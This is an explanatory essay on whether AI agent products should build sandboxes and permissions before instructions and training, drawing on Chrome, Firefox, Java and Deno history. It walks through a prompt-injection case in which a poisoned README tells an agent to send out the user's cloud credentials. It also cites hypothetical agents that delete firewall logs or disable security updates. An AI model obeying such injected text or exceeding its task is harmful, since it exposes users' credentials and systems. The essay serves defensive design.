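# Which safeguards to build first in AI agent products: sandboxes and permissions, or instructions and training

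## Two kinds of safeguard and the question of order

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it take actions, such as running commands on a computer or calling other services. Examples include a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests, and a customer-service system that can issue refunds on its own. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, passes information to the model and carries out the actions its output specifies.

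Developers can limit an agent with structural controls or behavioral guidance. Structural controls restrict what the agent can do, and software outside the model enforces them regardless of what the model decides. For example, an agent without the password to a database can't delete it. Behavioral guidance shapes what the model tends to do, through means such as training or a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's request). An agent that has the password can still delete the database despite an instruction not to.

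Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and the cyber security agencies of several governments all recommend using both kinds of safeguard. The harder question is what a team should build first, while the product is still a prototype, and what can wait until people are using it. The question has become more pressing as agents have gained more access. *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic engineering article from May 2026, reports that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine there.

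### The path of one action

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, traces how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles a request. In the example a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The first action goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. The user's sentence comes last. Ahead of it go the system message, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's file and network access, any project instructions the user has written, and the name of the current folder.
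2. The model turns the prompt into output, which is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. Here it is a request to run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file.
3. The harness receives the request and starts the command as a process on the user's machine.
4. The operating system opens the file, provided that the process has the right to open it. The harness adds the text to the prompt and queries the model again.

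The loop repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one request, until the model sends the user a message without calling another tool. The model never acts on the computer directly. For example, OpenAI says it trains its recent models to propose shell commands, which a separate orchestrator runs.

Now suppose a stranger has edited the README and hidden a sentence telling any AI agent to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside web address. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in what an agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. Anthropic also uses the example of a poisoned README, and points out that it can arrive through a connector that has passed its malware checks. The hidden sentence is now part of the prompt, and the model's next output may be a command that reads the credentials file and uploads it.

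Behavioral guidance acts on that output. Training may make the model unlikely to obey commands it finds in files, and the system prompt may also tell it not to. This often works. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training causes the agent to refuse. Guidance is less effective against a persistent attacker. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time once the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt.

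An approval gate acts after the model outputs a command and before the harness runs it. A person or a second model reviews the proposed upload and approves or rejects it.

Structural controls act in the harness and the operating system. The harness can block the command, or the operating system can deny access to the credentials file or block the network connection. Neither depends on why the model produced the command.

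The two kinds of safeguard are easy to confuse in a real product, because Codex's prompt describes the sandbox, the restricted environment in which its commands run. That description is guidance, and presumably it keeps the model from proposing commands that would fail. If someone deleted it, the operating system would still enforce the same limits. Bolin also notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's built-in shell tool. Tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits, so an attacker who can reach one may not face a sandbox.

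### The terms, and the mixed case of the approval gate

A permission is a rule that sets which resources a program, user or agent may use and which actions it may take. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a database but not write to it. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only certain files, network addresses and system functions. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a documentation page for its coding agent Claude Code, presents the sandbox as a set of boundaries defined up front, instead of a request for permission before each command.

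It matters which software enforces the rule. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the NVIDIA team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, argues that checks inside the harness are insufficient. Coding agents run programs they have just written. A harness can refuse `curl`, a common command for sending data, but a short script can open the same connection, and the harness can't see what the script does once it is running. Limits in the operating system cover the script too. Anthropic relies on this in Claude Code, where every process that a command starts inherits the command's restrictions.

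An egress control limits where a program may send data over the network. Claude Code uses a proxy server outside the sandbox that allows traffic only to approved domains. In the README attack, either a sandbox that hides the credentials file or an egress control that blocks the attacker's address would prevent the theft.

Blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Guidance mainly reduces the likelihood, while structural controls limit the damage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical scenario. An organisation gives an agent broad write access across the file system to install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the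 firewall logs, and the agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. The logs were within its blast radius from the day it got that access, whether or not anyone asked it to delete them.

The approval gate belongs partly to each kind. In the mechanism that OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes, a developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels customer orders, as needing approval. When the model requests that tool, the harness records an interruption instead of running it. The program then waits, for days if necessary, until somebody approves or rejects the call. The pause is structural, so no wording in the model's output can skip it.

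The decision at the end of the pause has no such guarantee. A reviewer can misread a command or stop paying attention after many requests (approval fatigue), and a reviewing model can misjudge. Once an action is approved, the gate offers no further protection. Anthropic warns Claude Code's users that a shell command they approve can write anywhere their own account can. Companies also disagree about how long an approval should last. NVIDIA's team wants fresh approval for every dangerous action, because one legitimate approval to edit a startup file could let an attacker edit it later. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff use Codex, where a user can approve a type of action for a whole session.

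### Why the order matters

The first version of a product gives its agent some level of access, and people build on it. Users write workflows that assume the agent can reach the network. Outside developers publish add-ons that start their own processes. Other programs begin to use the agent's output. The Australian agency and its partners describe this in a second invented scenario, in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. It reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the agent's outputs and trust its actions implicitly. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of its access, and can change contracts and approve payments.

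Anyone who wanted to narrow the purchasing agent's access after a year would have to find out which other agents needed which parts of it. The same difficulty affects any retrofit, meaning a structural control added to a product that people already use and other software already depends on. The new limit breaks some existing uses unless the developers make exceptions. Similar exceptions are common in coding agents. NVIDIA's team lists several components that often run outside the sandbox: hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments), the startup scripts of connected tools, and skills (packaged instructions that can include scripts). The team doesn't attribute these gaps specifically to late sandboxing, but an attacker can use them whatever their cause.

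The opposite risk is that a control designed before anyone understands the work will fit it badly. A team with a first prototype knows less than it will later about which files, domains and tools the agent needs. NVIDIA's team, which strongly favors sandboxing, concedes that lists of allowed and forbidden actions are hard to define for all users, because people use agents for such different things. Anthropic writes that it reached each of its containment designs gradually, after balancing what the agent needed to be able to do against how often the user had to step in. It had to rearrange an early virtual-machine design that left users stuck when the machine failed to start.

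One way to handle both risks is to start with narrow access and widen it over time, which the Australian agency and its partners recommend and call progressive deployment. Widening access rarely breaks anything that already works, but narrowing it often does, so a team that is unsure how much access to give has a reason to start with less.

A team can't correct a mistake in the architecture just by loosening a rule. Early on, the team has to decide where the agent's loop runs, which component holds the credentials, and whether add-ons run inside or outside the boundary. Other people's software then comes to depend on those decisions. Much of the disagreement about order is over whether a young product is more likely to get its rules or its architecture wrong.

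### The published advice

Anthropic's May 2026 article contains the plainest argument for structure. Its first principle is to design for containment at the environment layer, using sandboxes, virtual machines and egress controls, and then to steer behavior at the model layer. It supports this with two incidents in which data left by a permitted route and the model's defenses had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic's engineers also value boundaries because they work whatever the cause. If credentials never enter the sandbox, a careless user, an inventive model and an outside attacker are all unable to leak them. A tight enough boundary also lets the agent run unattended, without approval for each action.

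"First" in that principle could mean the layer a team should build earliest or the one it should rely on most. The wording is about design, which suggests build order. But the principle is a lesson from hindsight, since Claude Code launched with approval prompts and got its operating-system sandbox later. Anthropic also acknowledges that the model layer has to compensate where environmental defenses aren't available.

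Anthropic's earlier advice had a different emphasis. *Building effective agents* (December 2024) recommends starting with simple prompts, improving them through evaluation, and adding multi-step agents only where simpler solutions fall short. It says little about safeguards, recommending extensive testing in sandboxed environments "along with the appropriate guardrails" without ranking the two. Anthropic has since revised the text, which now names Claude models released in late 2025, but it still advises starting simple. The order it sets out is about complexity, so it would be a stretch to read it as advice to put guidance ahead of containment. A developer could follow both articles by writing a short prompt and running the agent in a container.

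OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, first issued in 2025, comes closer to putting guidance first. It defines an agent by its model, tools and instructions. For protection it relies mostly on "guardrails", a term it uses for classifiers that screen out off-topic or malicious requests, filters for personal data, and simple rules such as limits on input length. OpenAI suggests starting with data privacy and content safety, then adding guardrails in response to real failures and edge cases, and then adjusting the balance between security and user experience as the agent evolves.

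Approval gates come early in OpenAI's scheme. OpenAI recommends human oversight for sensitive or irreversible actions, such as large refunds, until confidence in the agent grows. Developers rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether it can write data and whether its effects are reversible, and the rating can trigger a pause. OpenAI also calls for strict access controls and standard software security, but it covers them in one sentence and doesn't say where they belong in the sequence.

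The guide has hardly changed, and its 2026 web version gives the same three steps in the same order as the original PDF. OpenAI's other advice has changed, though. Its March 2026 article on prompt injection recommends designing systems so that manipulation does limited damage even when it succeeds. The article compares an agent to a human support worker, who has rules to follow but also works within a system that caps refunds, because sooner or later a customer will fool the worker. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026), published in April, introduced built-in sandboxes in OpenAI's toolkit for developers. It advised developers to assume from the design stage that attackers will attempt injection and data theft, and to keep the harness separate from the machines that run model-written code, which helps keep credentials away from that code. OpenAI has not announced a reversal, and a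 newcomer who finds only the guide will still get the 2025 order.

NVIDIA's team doesn't discuss sequence. It calls three controls mandatory for agentic applications, which leaves little room for putting them off:

- Block network access to arbitrary sites, so that an attacker can't extract data or open a remote connection to the machine.
- Block writes outside the agent's workspace, because files elsewhere (the shell's startup file, for instance) can run automatically and carry an attack out of the sandbox.
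- Block writes to the agent's own configuration files wherever they are, even if the user would approve. Only a person editing by hand may change them.

In this scheme, the agent can read and write freely in most of its workspace and has access to a few named exceptions elsewhere. An organisation-wide list forbids certain paths, and nobody can override it. The user decides whether to approve anything these rules don't cover.

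The governments' guidance is the broadest of these documents. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced it on 1 May as joint work with the US National Security Agency and the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security centres. The agencies want developers to build mitigations into the design before development and deployment. They want agents to have only the access each task requires, and organisations to confine them to low-risk, non-sensitive work. The guidance also includes behavioral measures throughout, such as a clear hierarchy of instructions, explicit lists of things not to do, and adversarial training. The agencies don't rank the two kinds of safeguard, but they do prescribe an order for access, which should start small and grow only as evaluation supports it.

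### The case for starting with guidance

Guidance takes little effort to write, and a developer can change it in minutes. Claude Code reads project instructions from a plain text file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* suggests adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. Claude will read the line in the next session, and a developer can delete it if it turns out to be wrong. That speed is very useful for a prototype whose purpose may shift every week.

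The stronger argument is that file and network rules can't describe some harms. A coding agent in a perfect sandbox can still write a payroll program that underpays people, while touching only the files it should and sending nothing anywhere. NVIDIA's team explicitly excludes inaccurate or manipulated output from its guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility. The government agencies describe an agent that is told to maximise a server's uptime and disables security updates because they cause reboots. Narrower write access would have saved the firewall logs in the patching scenario, but it wouldn't help much here if managing updates is part of the agent's job. An approval gate might catch the change if the reviewer saw what was wrong with it. Otherwise the agent needs some understanding of what the uptime is for, and only instructions and training can provide that.

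A defender of structure can accept all of this and still point out that agents don't always follow guidance. Anthropic tells users that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude follows long files less reliably, and if two rules conflict, it may pick one arbitrarily. One of Anthropic's sample instructions is never to push code directly to a project's main branch, but for a team that needs a guarantee, the company recommends a hook or a permission setting that blocks the push whatever Claude decides.

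Starting with guidance also lets a team learn which limits it needs. While building an agent for a benchmark of real software bugs, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the model made mistakes with relative file paths after the agent had moved to another folder. They changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, and the model then used it without error. They knew to add this structural restriction because they had watched the agent fail.

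## Web browsers: isolation at launch in Chrome, added later in Firefox

Browser makers also had to decide which safeguards to build first. Google released Chrome in 2008 with a sandbox around the code that handles web pages. Firefox already had many users by then but no such sandbox, and Mozilla spent most of the next decade adding one.

A browser resembles an agent because it runs untrusted material with a user's access. A web page contains text, images and small programs written by a stranger, and the browser has to process them before it can display anything. *A new approach to browser security* (2008), from Chromium, the open-source project that Chrome is built on, points out that a browser spends most of its time on such input and that perfect code is almost impossible in a project of that size. Older browsers did all their work in one process (a running program with its own memory and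 rights), so an attacker who exploited a bug in the image decoder could do anything the browser could, such as reading the user's files. In the interview *Mozilla Firefox CTO on Browser War Stories*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that security researchers used to prove they had taken over a machine by making a web page launch the Windows calculator.

Browsers have no model to instruct, so the nearest equivalent to behavioral guidance is careful coding and quick patching, which also make failures rarer.

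### Chrome's design in 2008

Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, describe the design they worked on at Google. A privileged browser process runs with the user's rights. It manages the windows, cookies, saved passwords, disk and network. Separate renderer processes do the dangerous work of parsing pages, decoding images and running JavaScript, the language of programs inside web pages. Each renderer runs in a sandbox, and there is roughly one per tab. Loading a page works like this:

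1. The user types an address. The browser process receives the keystrokes and fetches the page.
2. The browser process sends the raw page to a renderer over a message channel, without parsing it.
3. The renderer parses the page, runs its scripts and draws the result into a bitmap, a grid of pixels in memory. If the page needs another file, the renderer sends a request to the browser process, which refuses most requests for files on the user's own disk.
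4. The renderer sends back the bitmap, and the browser process copies it to the screen.

On Windows, the sandbox depends on the security token, a credential the operating system checks whenever a process tries to open a file or another protected object. Chrome restricts the renderer's token so that almost every check fails.

Users need to upload files, such as email attachments, but a renderer that could upload any file it named would let an attacker steal any file on the disk. Chrome's browser process therefore displays the file picker, and Chrome treats the user's choice as permission for that renderer to upload that file until the renderer exits. This approval step takes no extra attention from the user, who had to choose the file anyway.

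To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues classified 129 vulnerabilities that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008. Of these, 54 let an attacker run arbitrary code, and 38 of the 54 were in components that Chrome puts in the sandbox. The researchers acknowledge that counting other browsers' old bugs is a rough method. A bug they found in Chrome itself, shortly before the first beta release, provided a better test. Chrome's renderer would follow references hidden in a page to outside files, including files on the user's disk. The browser process blocked those requests, although nobody had written its rule with that bug in mind.

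Google's engineers added Chrome's isolation boundary after the first prototype. They worked out much of it while prototyping, and put it in place before outsiders had built anything it would break. In Chromium's *What's Up With Processes* (2023), Darin Fisher, who wrote the original multi-process code, says that the first idea was to let web pages run concurrently. The earliest version ran WebKit, Apple's rendering engine, in a second process and placed its window inside Chrome's own. The team later switched to sending bitmaps. It moved network access into the browser process partly so that all tabs would share one set of cookies, and partly because it had begun to want a sandbox. By then the renderers needed very little direct access, so a sandbox had little to remove.

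Although Chrome was a new browser, it had to make an exception to its sandbox for plug-ins, which other companies had already written. Flash, which most online video needed at the time, used the microphone, the webcam and the disk. Chrome ran each plug-in in its own process so that a crash wouldn't take down the browser, but by default plug-ins ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights. An experimental setting could sandbox them, though this risked breaking them.

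### Firefox's retrofit, 2009 to 2018

Mozilla was thinking about a multi-process browser before Google announced Chrome, according to project leader Benjamin Smedberg, cited in Linux Pro Magazine's *Electrolysis*. Ars Technica's *Mozilla sets plan to dump Firefox add-ons, move to Chrome-like extensions* (2015) reports that work on the project, which Mozilla called Electrolysis, began in 2009, stopped in 2011 and resumed in 2013.

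Mozilla's *Electrolysis/Archive* lists the project's initial goals as a more responsive interface, fewer crashes and better performance. It mentions security only as a potential future goal and leaves sandboxing to "future phases". Mozilla began with the mobile version of Firefox and optimistically hoped to have it ready for release, with extensions working, by July 2010. Plug-ins moved into their own process in June 2010, but web pages in desktop Firefox didn't follow until 2016.

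Chrome launched with separate processes and a sandbox, but Firefox had to be split into parent and child processes before a sandbox could be an effective control, as Mozilla's *Sandbox Architecture* explains. An operating system generally applies restrictions to a whole process, so while Firefox's web pages and interface shared one, Mozilla couldn't take file access away from the pages without also taking it from the interface. In April 2016, Mozilla's *The “Why” of Electrolysis* still described restrictive sandboxes for web content as something that the split would make easier.

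Mozilla released the change cautiously. According to its project page, *Electrolysis*, Firefox 48 turned it on in August 2016 for 1% of eligible users, and Mozilla planned to reach all of them during that release. Eligible users had no add-ons and did not use accessibility tools such as screen readers. Firefox 49 extended the change to users of a short list of add-ons, and Firefox 50 added extensions that their developers had marked as compatible. To save memory, Firefox at first ran all web pages in a single extra process, and it began using several in June 2017. In Mozilla's tests, the multi-process version had used 10–20% more memory than the old one. Mozilla declared Electrolysis complete on 1 May 2018.

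### Why add-ons slowed it down

Much of Firefox's appeal came from its add-ons, and Mozilla had given them almost unlimited access. Holley explained to Ryan that Firefox's user interface was written in JavaScript and markup, like a web page, and that an add-on could insert its code anywhere in it. Because there was no defined interface between the browser and its add-ons, add-ons relied on undocumented details of how the browser worked and broke when Mozilla changed them.

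Splitting Firefox into processes broke a very common add-on technique. Previously, an add-on running in the browser's interface could read a page's contents directly and get the result immediately. After the split, the page was in a separate process with its own memory, so the add-on had to send a message and continue with other work until the reply came. Many add-on developers had to restructure their code.

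Mozilla looked for ways to spare developers from rewriting their add-ons. One engineer read the source code of about 25 of the most popular add-ons to estimate how much of each would need rewriting, and described the results in *How Chrome Code Touches Content* ("chrome" here is an old term for a browser's interface, not Google's browser). Mozilla's *Electrolysis/Extension Compatibility* considers having Mozilla engineers port the leading add-ons, as the mobile team had done for Adblock Plus. It also discusses wrappers, which stand in for the contents of a page and pass each request to the other process. Wrappers keep old add-ons working, but the whole interface can freeze while it waits for a slow page. This conflicted with the project's main goal, which was a more responsive interface. Mozilla provided wrappers anyway, as a temporary measure, and warned developers that they could make add-ons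 slower.

Mozilla eventually dropped the old system, and from Firefox 57 onward the browser accepted only WebExtensions, which resemble Chrome's extensions and work through a fixed set of functions. David Teller, a Mozilla engineer, defends the decision in *Why Did Mozilla Remove XUL Add-ons?* (2020). He writes that the work of maintaining the old mechanism kept growing until it stopped attempts to make Firefox secure or fast, and that it was also driving away add-on developers. Mozilla had already tried Jetpack, an alternative add-on system with a limited interface and permissions. According to the part of Teller's post reproduced on dotat.at, Jetpack add-ons could rarely break Firefox or each other, and Mozilla could test the interface properly, but the add-ons could also do less.

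Teller concedes that WebExtensions are less powerful than what they replaced. The retrofit also burdened developers outside Mozilla, who had to rewrite their add-ons or abandon them. An add-on could not continue if it needed something the new interface didn't offer.

### Site Isolation in Chrome, and Spectre

Chrome's first sandbox protected the computer from web pages, but it didn't protect websites from each other. The same-origin policy stops a page from reading another site's data, and in 2008 Chrome relied on code inside the renderer to enforce it. An attacker who took over a renderer also controlled that check, and could collect the user's cookies for every website and read every saved password. Barth and colleagues acknowledged this and put the problem outside the scope of their design. Educated Guesswork's *Understanding The Web Security Model, Part VI* notes that the problem became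 more serious as people moved their banking and email to the web.

The main technical obstacle was frames, the areas of a page that show content from elsewhere, such as an advertisement or an embedded video. WebKit drew a page and all its frames in one process. Fisher recalls that the team talked before launch about isolating websites from each other, and that Charles Reis, then an intern, was already researching it. But Google was using an engine it didn't control and didn't have the staff to maintain its own version. Isolation also risked breaking existing sites. Barth and colleagues note that earlier research browsers had sacrificed compatibility with existing sites to achieve this kind of isolation.

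Google's eventual solution, Site Isolation, assigns each renderer to a single website. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how it works. The browser process records which site each renderer belongs to and blocks the renderer from getting any other site's cookies, passwords or permissions. If a page contains a frame from a second site, a separate renderer draws the frame, and the page's own renderer holds only a placeholder.

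That still left a loophole, because pages are allowed to load scripts and images from other sites. A malicious page could request a user's account data as if it were a script. The request would fail, but by then the data would be in the attacker's process. Chrome now filters such responses before they arrive. Many web servers label their files wrongly, and a filter that relied on labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses, including many legitimate ones. The team made the filter also check the beginning of each file, which reduced the share of responses blocked to below 1%.

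All this took five years. Reis and colleagues count about 4,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) from around 350 contributors, who added or changed about 450,000 lines in 9,000 files. Much of the work was on features unrelated to security. Engineers had to revise find-in-page, printing and screen-reader support because each had been written for a page and its frames running in the same process.

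Like Mozilla, Google introduced the change in stages. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome 56 separated web content from the privileged pages of extensions, which affected only about 1% of page loads. Chrome 63 offered full isolation as an option, and in mid-2018 Chrome 67 turned it on for all sites on desktop. Chrome 77 extended it to Android, but only for sites that users log into and on devices with at least 2 GB of memory.

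Reis and colleagues found that Site Isolation increased Chrome's total memory use by 9–13% for ordinary Windows desktop users in October 2018. The time until a page first displayed content rose by no more than 2.25%.

Google accepted the extra memory use because of Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in early 2018 along with a related one, Meltdown. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. A wrong guess leaves traces in the processor's cache, and a program with a precise enough clock can use them to work out data it shouldn't be able to read. JavaScript on a web page could use this method to read memory anywhere in its own process, even if the browser had no bugs.

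Browser makers first responded by making the clocks available to web pages less precise. They also changed their JavaScript compilers, which slowed some programs by up to 15%. Reis and colleagues judged that neither measure was enough, since attackers could build other clocks and new variants of the attack kept appearing. Site Isolation instead moves the valuable data out of the attacker's process. The team had already spent years developing it as a defense against browser bugs when Spectre made it urgent, so Google could turn it on within months. With this stronger boundary in place, Chrome restored the precise clocks and removed the compiler changes.

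There is some evidence that the boundary also works against ordinary bugs. In the six months before the launch, Google received nine reports of flaws that bypassed the same-origin policy. It received two in the six months after, and Site Isolation contained both. The numbers are small, and researchers may have shifted to other kinds of flaw.

Firefox also needed to isolate sites from one another. Mozilla had already done part of the work in Electrolysis, its earlier project to split Firefox into multiple processes. But *Introducing Firefox's new Site Isolation Security Architecture* explains that in April 2021 Firefox still distributed ordinary websites among eight processes, so a user's bank and an attacker's page could end up in the same one. By May 2021 Mozilla was testing a version with a separate process for each site. Chrome and Firefox now both have full site isolation, according to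 Educated Guesswork.

### How much of Firefox's delay came from starting late

Chrome sandboxed pages at its launch in 2008, and Firefox didn't begin moving its desktop users to separate processes until 2016. Much of that eight-year gap had causes other than the difficulty of adding isolation to an existing browser.

Google had a fresh start with Chrome, which had no existing users to upset. Chrome also had no extension system when Barth and colleagues wrote their paper, so Google could later design one to fit the process boundary. Some of Chrome's builders had worked on older browsers. Ben Goodger, for example, worked at Netscape and Mozilla before Google, according to Igalia's *blinkon 13 history*. But Firefox had inherited about 10 million lines of code from Netscape, by Holley's estimate, and much of it had no clear owner. Its single-process design dated from 1993, when web pages contained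 far less active code and the designers could hardly have known what browsers would need in 2008.

Mozilla also made choices that slowed it down. Work on Electrolysis stalled for about two years. Holley told Ryan that there was some early denial about how valuable Chrome's architecture was, and that Firefox OS, Mozilla's unsuccessful phone operating system, competed for resources just when Firefox needed them most. Mozilla was also counting on rewriting much of the browser engine in Rust, a new programming language that prevents many memory bugs. Educated Guesswork notes that the rewrite would have allowed a gradual transition without breaking add-ons, but there was far too much code to replace. The rewrite wouldn't have stopped Spectre either, because the new engine would still have kept different websites in one process.

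Other established browsers made the change sooner. By Mozilla's account, Internet Explorer was running multiple processes in a test version in early 2008, about six months before Chrome appeared, and Safari followed in 2011. These dates don't show how much work Microsoft and Apple had to do, but they suggest that Firefox's age alone can't explain its delay. The add-ons and the divided resources probably explain more of it.

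Site Isolation is a clearer example of how much work a retrofit takes. It took five years, even though it happened within one well-funded company and could build on Chrome's existing process boundary. Nobody knows how much work it would have taken in 2008. Google didn't control the rendering engine then, and insisting on full isolation might have meant a much later launch or a browser that broke popular websites. Fisher says that Chrome's original multi-process design made it possible to imagine Site Isolation. Chrome's history therefore supports building a basic boundary early, but it doesn't show that a team should delay its product until the boundary is complete.

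### What carries over to agents

Firefox's experience with add-ons seems to be the part of this history that applies best to agents. A team that lets outside tools and scripts run with the user's full rights is promising developers the same kind of access that Firefox promised its add-on developers, and withdrawing it later will break what they have built. Where add-ons run is probably the hardest early architectural decision to postpone.

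Agents can also have a gap like Chrome's original one. Suppose an agent runs in a sandbox that protects the files on the user's laptop, but one session can both read a stranger's web page and use the user's logged-in email account. The account is still exposed, as a Chrome user's accounts were in 2008. Reis and colleagues advise other applications that display untrusted web content to use the operating system's boundaries to keep different parties' data apart. For agents, this could mean separate sessions with separate credentials.

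Prompt injection is also like Spectre in that neither depends on a bug that a developer can patch. Reis and colleagues argue that this is why browsers need an architectural defense against Spectre.

The comparison with browsers is limited because agents have no equivalent of the same-origin policy, the rule that defines whose data is whose. Browser makers already had that rule, and Site Isolation enforced it more safely by putting sites in separate processes. A user may want an agent to read a web page and write an email about it, so an agent often has to move information from one source to another. A process boundary also can't separate two pieces of text that the model has to read together.

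Agents also need more access than a browser's renderer, which mostly receives page data and user input and sends back pixels. A coding agent has to edit files and run programs. The Chrome team could test its restrictions on existing websites. Barth and colleagues ran 10,115 compatibility tests and visited each of the 500 most popular websites by hand, fixing whatever didn't work. A team building a new kind of agent has no comparable set of existing tasks to test against.

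## Java, Deno and Node.js: permission systems built in early or added late

Chrome's users never had to configure its sandbox, because a web page needs much the same access on every computer. Programs written for a general platform differ far more in the access they need, so somebody has to decide which files and network addresses each one may use. Java had a permission system from its first release in 1996, but its maintainers eventually disabled it. Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, has always blocked access by default. Node.js, an older and much more popular way to run JavaScript, added permissions in 2023, after developers had already written a huge number of packages assuming full access.

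### Java's Security Manager

In the 1990s, web browsers could download and run small Java programs called applets. Since an applet might come from anyone, Java ran it in a sandbox that blocked its access to the user's files and the network. *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, describes how a component called the Security Manager enforced these limits. Java's standard library called the Security Manager before operations such as opening a file. The Security Manager allowed all operations by code from the local machine and blocked these operations by remote code. The library had only eight core packages, so its developers could put a check in front of every sensitive operation.

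This rule was soon too simple. Java began to accept signed applets, which could have the same access as local programs. The library was also growing quickly, and local code could use new features such as database connections without any limit. For Java 1.2, the maintainers redesigned the Security Manager to treat all code as untrusted, including local programs. Users could then grant specific permissions to specific code. The maintainers wanted to limit the damage from mistakes in legitimate programs as well as from malicious applets.

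Suppose that an application calls a reporting library, which tries to write a file:

1. The reporting library calls the standard library's code for writing files.
2. The standard library passes the request to the Security Manager.
3. The Security Manager looks up the permissions of all the code whose calls led to this point, which includes both the reporting library and the application.
4. If any of that code lacks permission to write the file, the operation fails with an error.

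Checking every caller stops an untrusted program from using a trusted library to do something the program isn't allowed to do itself, but it can also block harmless operations. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley give the example of a program that has no permission to read files and asks Java for the local time. Java has to read its own time-zone file to answer, so the standard library asserts its own permission for that read, and the Security Manager ignores the program's lack of permission.

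### Why Java's maintainers gave it up

The Security Manager was always off by default for programs started from the command line. OpenJDK attributes this to the time the checks took, while Mullan and Buckley attribute it to the complexity of the permission scheme.

A developer who turned on Java's Security Manager had to list every permission the program needed. Someone who only wanted to restrict which files a program could read still had to grant permission for writing files and for every other sensitive operation, because the Security Manager refused anything that wasn't on the list. It also checked every caller, so if a library needed a permission, the application generally needed it too, even if the application's own code never used it. Library developers could prevent this by asserting their own permissions, but the rules for doing so safely were more complicated than most of them cared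 to learn. The easiest solution was to grant `AllPermission`, which allowed everything. Mullan and Buckley write that, in their experience, most of the few applications that enabled the Security Manager granted it to all their code.

Java's maintainers had to support the Security Manager throughout the standard library in case somebody enabled it. More than 1,000 methods had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to assert their own permissions. The library team reviewed every change to these methods, designed every new feature with permissions in mind, and maintained about 4,000 tests.

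Applets, the main reason for the Security Manager, were also disappearing. Oracle removed the applet browser plug-in from its version of Java in 2018. By OpenJDK's count, the Security Manager couldn't address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list. Many current attacks use malicious data, such as a document that causes a legitimate program to misbehave, and the maintainers wanted to spend their time defending against those attacks.

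OpenJDK deprecated the Security Manager in 2021, and Java 17, released that year, warned anyone who enabled it. The maintainers had considered keeping it without improving it, but they would still have had to maintain it. Java 24 treats any attempt to enable it as an error and doesn't start the program. Mullan (2024) announced in *Integrated* that the code for this change had been merged that November. About 95% of the changes were to tests and specifications.

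The evidence of low use comes from people who wanted to stop maintaining the Security Manager, and they don't give a count of the applications that enabled it. Still, Mullan and Buckley report hardly any discussion of the warnings in Java 17, even though many companies had upgraded to it. Few tools supported the Security Manager, and several of them, including the web server Tomcat, have since dropped that support.

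Some people did object. In *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, Firmstone argues from the principle of least privilege, which holds that code should have only the access it needs. In the mailing-list thread *New candidate JEP* (Bateman, 2024), a user named Lothar Kimmeringer complained to Bateman, an OpenJDK developer, that operating-system controls were no substitute because his application had to run on any operating system, which was why its developers had chosen Java 20 years earlier. Bateman recommended a tool that rewrites the application's calls as it loads.

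The maintainers still want people to sandbox Java programs. Mullan and Buckley advise doing it from outside Java, with containers, virtual machines or operating system features. They consider these easier to learn, and far more people use them.

### Deno's flags

In a 2018 talk, Node.js creator Ryan Dahl described what he would do differently. *Thank you, Deno* (Clarke, 2026) lists blocking access by default among Dahl's points. Dahl released Deno in 2020. According to Deno's *Security and permissions*, a program starts with no access to files, the network or environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to programs, often including passwords), and it can't start other programs. If somebody is running the program in a terminal, Deno pauses and asks for permission when the program tries to do any of these things. If not, the operation fails.

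Developers can avoid the questions by granting permissions in the command that starts the program. This command lets a program contact one website and gives it no other access:

`deno run --allow-net=example.com main.ts`

This one allows everything:

`deno run -A main.ts`

Deno's *Permissions* describes the security of the second command as the same as that of Node.js, "ie none".

Deno's permissions normally apply to a whole program, so a developer doesn't have to work out which library called which, as Java developers did. But every package a program imports gets all of the program's permissions. AlHamdan and Staicu (2025), in *Welcome to Jurassic Park*, recommend giving individual packages fewer rights, which could bring back some of the complexity that put developers off Java's system.

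### How often people grant too much

AlHamdan and Staicu also provide the best evidence on how people use the flags. They collected 5,400 packages from Deno's main registry in November 2022 and searched each package's README for instructions to grant permissions. Only 1,123 packages had any. Of these, 53 listed narrow permissions, such as access to one folder, and 33 listed permission for everything. Granting a whole category was much more common. For network access, 385 packages used the blanket flag and 29 named particular hosts.

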